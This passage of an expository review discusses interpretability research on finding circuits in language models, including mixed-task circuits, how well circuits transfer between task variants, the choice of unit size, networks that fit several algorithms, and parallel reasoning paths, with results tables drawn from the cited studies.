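A circuit can also look simpler than the computation behind it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined prompts from two unrelated tasks and extracted one circuit from the mixture. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A faithfulness of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

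| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit, which is mostly a combination of the two separate circuits, passes both tests, although each separate circuit fails on the other's task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 percent are in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

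The same thing could happen within one task, where researchers have no obvious reason to separate the prompts. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of words involved. For 136 pairs of variants in three models, they tested whether the circuit from each variant also worked on the other:

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
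|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In all nine copying pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' result. The Mary-and-John task looks less uniform. Its variants included sentences with three people and sentences with letters instead of names, and in 4 of 21 pairs neither circuit worked on the other variant. "The Mary-and-John circuit" may therefore refer to different circuits for different kinds of sentences.

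Success in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell gradually as the positions moved apart. This looks more like a changing mixture of mechanisms than eight separate ones.

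Overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits do the same thing. Among the pairs that failed in both directions, the median overlap was 45 percent. Makou and colleagues' copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only about 37 percent but worked on each other's data. The studies used different models and search methods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but neither study could have identified the equivalent circuits from overlap alone.

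Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They estimated how much each connection mattered on each prompt and clustered the prompts by these estimates. For the seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits also divided clearly by variant. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it seems to detect only large differences in mechanism.

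### Coarse and fine units

If the parts of a circuit are interchangeable, a coarser description might hide their differences. Makou and colleagues saw this happen when they retested the core common to all five groups, this time keeping every outgoing connection from its components. Accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, with the largest increase in Pythia-1.4B. They treat this as a flaw in the usual way of testing circuits, because it makes an incomplete set of connections look sufficient. The result is more encouraging on whether a short description exists, since the components in the core could do most of the task even though the selected connections between them could not.

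But a coarse description can be stable because it says very little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the most important 10 percent of units. The units that appeared for at least half of the prompts formed the task's circuit. They then measured two properties:

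- Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed.

| Units | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of heads and whole MLP layers were nearly the same from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed from prompt to prompt. A second method of estimating importance showed the same pattern, with a specificity of 5.4 points for heads and MLP layers and 26.8 for neurons. Features extracted with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into more interpretable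 parts, behaved much like neurons in the one model tested.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers may do general work that almost any prompt requires. The circuits were mostly not task-specific, with addition as the main exception. Removing only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

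The component circuits depended more on the method of estimating importance than on the task. Circuits found by two methods on the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those found by one of the methods on two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

These results count against a simple version of the compact reading, in which replacing neurons with larger units is enough. The computation could still follow a common rule. Different neurons could hold different numbers or facts while later components process them in the same way, much as induction heads copy any token with one rule. Some behaviors also have a small core even at the level of single neurons. In Ahmad and colleagues' four models, one or two neurons carry much of the true-or-false verdict. A useful description may have to combine general rules with units that vary from prompt to prompt, which neither kind of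 circuit does.

### One network, several algorithms

Even a compact algorithm may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained them on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two different formulas compute it:

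- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues searched a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each for circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and found many. They could also interpret a single circuit in several valid ways by assigning different logical steps to the same neurons.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the neurons gave the same output. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

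This is a problem for both readings. The network is too small for its computation to be spread over thousands of connections, yet more than one algorithm passes the tests. A researcher who finds one of them therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. The result comes from toy networks without attention, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a model's behavior, but understanding how the model works requires stricter tests or several kinds of evidence that support the same explanation. Self-repair provides one such test, because two algorithms that make the same predictions for the intact model may predict different responses when several parts are missing.

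### Parallel paths in step-by-step reasoning

The clearest candidates for active copies in a larger model come from step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate conclusions before its answer. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2 7B on problems that required combining several statements about made-up categories. It found several parallel paths that produce the answer, some drawing on the original question and others on the reasoning the model has already written. The attention heads that write the answer are mostly in the second half of the network.

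These paths are active in the same run, so they are not idle backups. They use different sources of information and could disagree if the written reasoning contained a mistake, so they are more like separate ways of reaching the answer than duplicates. To show that each path is sufficient, an experimenter would have to block all the others and prevent later components from compensating.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites Dutta and colleagues, who found that the heads they identified for one part of the reasoning process were enough to retain over 90 percent accuracy on the other parts. Several paths can therefore share the same heads. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model computes an answer directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two approaches converge in later layers. It also reports that models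 can reach the right answer after an internal mistake in an early step, which would be expected if a second path were available.

A full explanation of a model that uses both a direct path and a step-by-step path would have to describe each path and how the model combines them. That explanation would be longer than an account of one path, but the computation would still have parts that can be described.

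### Evidence from larger models

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model in the circuit comparisons was Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the detailed comparisons used GPT-2 small or Pythia models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches take a lot of compute even at that size. Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time for their 75 copying circuits.

In their results, the circuits in larger models shared fewer connections but were at least as interchangeable. The share of connections common to all circuits fell from 65.5 percent in Pythia-70M to 15.4 percent in Pythia-1.4B, while transfer between groups of tokens rose from 81 to 97 percent. If this trend continued, circuits from a frontier model could have very little in common and still carry out the same computation. But five models from one family are too few to support that prediction, and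 the smallest model was much worse at the task, which may explain part of the trend.
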